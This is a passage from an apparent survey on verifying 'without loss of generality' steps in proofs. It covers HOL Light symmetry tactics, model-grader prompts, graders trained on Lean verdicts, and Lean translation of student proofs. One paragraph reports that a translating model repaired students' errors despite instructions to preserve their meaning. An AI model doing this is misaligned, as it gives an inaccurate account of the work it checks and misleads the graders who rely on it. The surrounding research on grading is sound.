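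Unruh also provides lemmas for sorting three, four or five variables. Five variables have 120 possible orders, but the user only has to show that the claim still holds after each of four swaps of neighbouring variables.

### Symmetry in geometry

A geometric claim usually involves several concepts, such as distances, angles and midpoints, and a proof of symmetry has to deal with each one. Harrison's tactics for HOL Light, small programs that carry out proof steps, automate most of this work. They use stored theorems about how each concept behaves under translations or linear maps, and anyone who defines a new concept adds a theorem for it.

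For example, one tactic moves a chosen point to the origin.

1. It replaces the chosen point by a translated copy.
2. It translates all the other points and sets in the statement in the same way. This loses nothing, because every point is the translation of some point.
3. It rewrites the statement from the inside out with the stored theorems. The midpoint of two translated points, for instance, becomes the translation of their midpoint, and an angle between translated points becomes the original angle.
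4. If all the translations cancel, the user sees only the special case.

In this way, one command reduces the formula for the volume of a ball to the case where the ball is centred at the origin. If some translations don't cancel, the tactic returns the unfinished symmetry claim as an extra goal. The user can then prove it by hand, or may notice that a concept has no stored theorem yet.

An unfinished goal can also mean that the symmetry is false. For example, the claim that every ball contains the origin is false, but it holds for balls centred at the origin, so a careless proof could say "WLOG, the centre is the origin". The tactic would leave the goal of proving that a translated ball contains the origin exactly when the original ball does. This can't be proved, because the translation moves the ball but not the origin.

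Harrison built these tactics because proving such symmetries by hand is laborious. Hales needed nearly one hundred lemmas for a formal proof of the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. In the passage that Harrison quotes, Hales calls formal proofs by symmetry "much harder than anticipated" and says he had to prove the lemmas from the foundations up. Harrison's library still needs such lemmas, but once a lemma about angles is stored, it can be reused for every later theorem about angles.

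### Detecting symmetry automatically

Finding symmetries can also speed up computer algebra. A program can turn a geometric claim about N points in the plane into an algebraic one with 2N variables, two for each point. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition, a standard method for deciding such claims, takes time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Placing one corner of a triangle at the origin and another on the x-axis cuts the variables from six to three. If the method took exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for n variables, this would reduce the number of steps from about 10¹⁹ to 256. The program must first verify that the claim allows this placement.

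For symmetries that only rename things, logic provides a precise test. Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, proves that a derivation survives a consistent renaming of its symbols. If some premises imply a conclusion, the renamed premises imply the renamed conclusion, because one can rename every line of the proof. Swanson uses this to justify WLOG steps under two conditions:

- The premises imply that at least one of the listed cases holds.
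- For each case, some renaming turns the special case into it and leaves the premises and the conclusion unchanged, up to logical equivalence.

The first condition ensures that the cases cover every possibility, and the second ensures that a proof of one case carries over to the others. Checking both also reveals when a proof has overlooked a tie. The cases a < b and b < a don't cover every possibility if a and b can be equal. Adding a = b satisfies the first condition but violates the second, because no renaming turns a < b into a = b.

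A program can apply this test by trying each swap and comparing the result with the original statement. For polynomials, it can expand both versions and compare their coefficients. For general logical formulas, no algorithm can always decide whether two versions are equivalent, so a program may miss a true symmetry. Renaming variables also can't justify scaling, moving a figure or replacing a polynomial by one of its divisors. The test would also miss "WLOG, a ≥ b ≥ c" for S ≤ 4, which is valid but doesn't rest on a symmetry.

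### Asking a model grader to check coverage

Some prompts for model graders already mention missing cases. The prompt that Dekoninck and colleagues used lists missing edge cases and "overgeneralization", which means proving specific cases without proving the general one. The prompt in *ProofVerifier* (2026) bans testing special cases as a proof. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for research-level theoretical computer science, is stricter. Its grader must confirm that "all quantified cases and allowed boundary cases are covered" before accepting a proof, and must reject the proof if any check remains unresolved.

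It is unclear how much these lines help with WLOG steps, because each is one instruction among many. IneqMath's toy-case judge had a similar instruction and still accepted a solution that set a = b = c = t. Requiring the grader to write down the transformation and the rewritten conclusion might work better, since a reader or a program could then check both.

Strict prompts may also reject more valid reductions. Under the *TCSAlgBench* prompt, the grader must treat an unjustified step as not established, even if it looks routine. A grader that followed this literally would fail an olympiad proof that assumes without explanation that the vertices of a triangle run anticlockwise. This strictness may be acceptable in a training reward, because a model can learn to write out the justification, but it would be too harsh for scoring human contestants.

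In step 5 of the procedure, a short program can search the discarded case for a counterexample, which is easy to verify once found. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, uses code to check the objects that models construct, including counterexamples. The code doesn't evaluate the written proof, and a valid construction doesn't guarantee that the proof is complete.

### Training a grader on Lean's verdicts

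Formal checks can also improve a grader that reads only prose. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs in which every sentence was paired with a Lean step. The models got no feedback from Lean while writing, so their mistakes stayed in the proofs. Lean then checked the steps in order, and the researchers labeled the first failed step and everything after it as incorrect. A second model sorted the failures into mathematical errors and formalisation errors. A false reduction could fall under the mathematical class "missing case or side condition", though it might also count as an "unjustified assumption".

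The resulting data contain 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labeled steps, with no human annotation. The researchers used the data to train a small grader with 4 billion parameters and tested it on 200 other proofs. The share of proofs on which it labeled every step correctly rose from 48.2% to 74.7%. Training the same model on human labels from an older dataset raised the share only to 60.3%.

The gain was smaller in a more practical test. When the grader had to pick one of 16 proofs of an olympiad-level problem, it chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice. None of these figures measures how well the grader detects a missing case.

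One of the 200 test proofs suggests that checking a proof step by step can miss such gaps. The task was to show that a sum of quadratics is zero at two different numbers. The proof established an inequality, introduced a name for a sum, and stopped without producing either number. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, accepted all 19 steps, while a longer-trained version of the small grader rejected the last one. The commercial models may have missed the gap partly because they had to label each step, and a missing step, like a discarded case, has no label.

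Lean's labels also contain many false alarms. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 review 30 rejected steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, without seeing the labels. It judged 13 of the 30 sound in each class. Most of these were correct steps whose Lean version had failed for formal reasons. A valid WLOG step could easily fail in the same way, because symmetries are often tedious to formalise.

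Filtering out false alarms may also remove false reductions. If a model applies a WLOG theorem in Lean without the symmetry it requires, the failure could count as "theorem misapplication". Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues excluded proofs whose first failure was in that category, because the reviewer had judged 26 of 30 such steps sound. A grader trained on the remaining proofs would then have fewer examples of false reductions to learn from.

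Their grader may also be too strict about valid but unproved reductions. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. Their grader scored 74.9 on this benchmark, compared with 83.0 for the grader trained on human labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this difference in labeling explains most of the gap, but they haven't tested that directly.

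### Translating a finished proof into Lean

Another approach is to translate each proof into Lean and check the translation. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on students' proofs from an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs fully correct. The paper's system marked 11 of these as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it rejected more than a quarter of the correct proofs. It rarely accepted a flawed one.

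LeanSide sometimes failed to prove a valid step, for instance because the student had used an uncommon strategy. To return feedback quickly, it relies on fast models and a library of small lemmas. The researchers prepared these lemmas for each problem and tested them mostly on old exam answers. A grader for new research problems would have no such library.

The translation could also change the student's argument. Experts found that 22 of the 117 incorrect steps had an unfaithful translation, compared with 18 of the 1,038 correct ones. Often, a small error kept the Lean statement from compiling, and the translating model corrected it despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. If a translator repaired a false reduction, for instance by adding a proof of the discarded case, Lean would accept an argument the student never made.

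LeanSide sorts the sentences of a student's proof into assertions, which it tries to prove, and declarations, such as new assumptions, which it always marks as fine. "WLOG, a ≤ b" could well count as a declaration. The missing justification would then show up only at the end, when the system tries to combine the student's steps into a proof of the whole theorem. Error messages from that stage were the least helpful. Experts found that only 3 of 13 explained the problem accurately, compared with 61 of 97 for single steps.

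### When the formal statement differs from the original

A formal check of a proof doesn't show that the formal statement matches the original problem. *FMC* (2025), which translates competition problems into Lean, notes that a translation can pass Lean's syntax checks but have missing conditions, incorrect assumptions or the wrong goal. *Grading the Graders* (2026) makes a similar point about coverage. Lean's kernel checks the proof of the stated theorem, but if a model wrote the statement, nothing has checked that it includes every case.

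For example, a translator might move the assumption "a ≤ b ≤ c" from the proof of S ≤ 27/8 into the theorem's hypotheses. The formal theorem would then be true, and Lean would accept its proof because the proof would no longer contain the false reduction.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines several checks against such differences. One model compares the formal statement directly with the original. Another translates the formal statement back into English without seeing any comments, so that a judge can compare the two English versions. There is also a numerical check and a vacuity check, which looks for theorems that hold only because nothing satisfies their hypotheses.

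The vacuity check wouldn't catch the extra condition a ≤ b ≤ c, because triples such as (0, 1, 2) satisfy it. A numerical check that used only values allowed by the formal hypothesis would also miss it. The back-translation should reveal the condition, but a language model still has to detect that the original theorem doesn't contain it.
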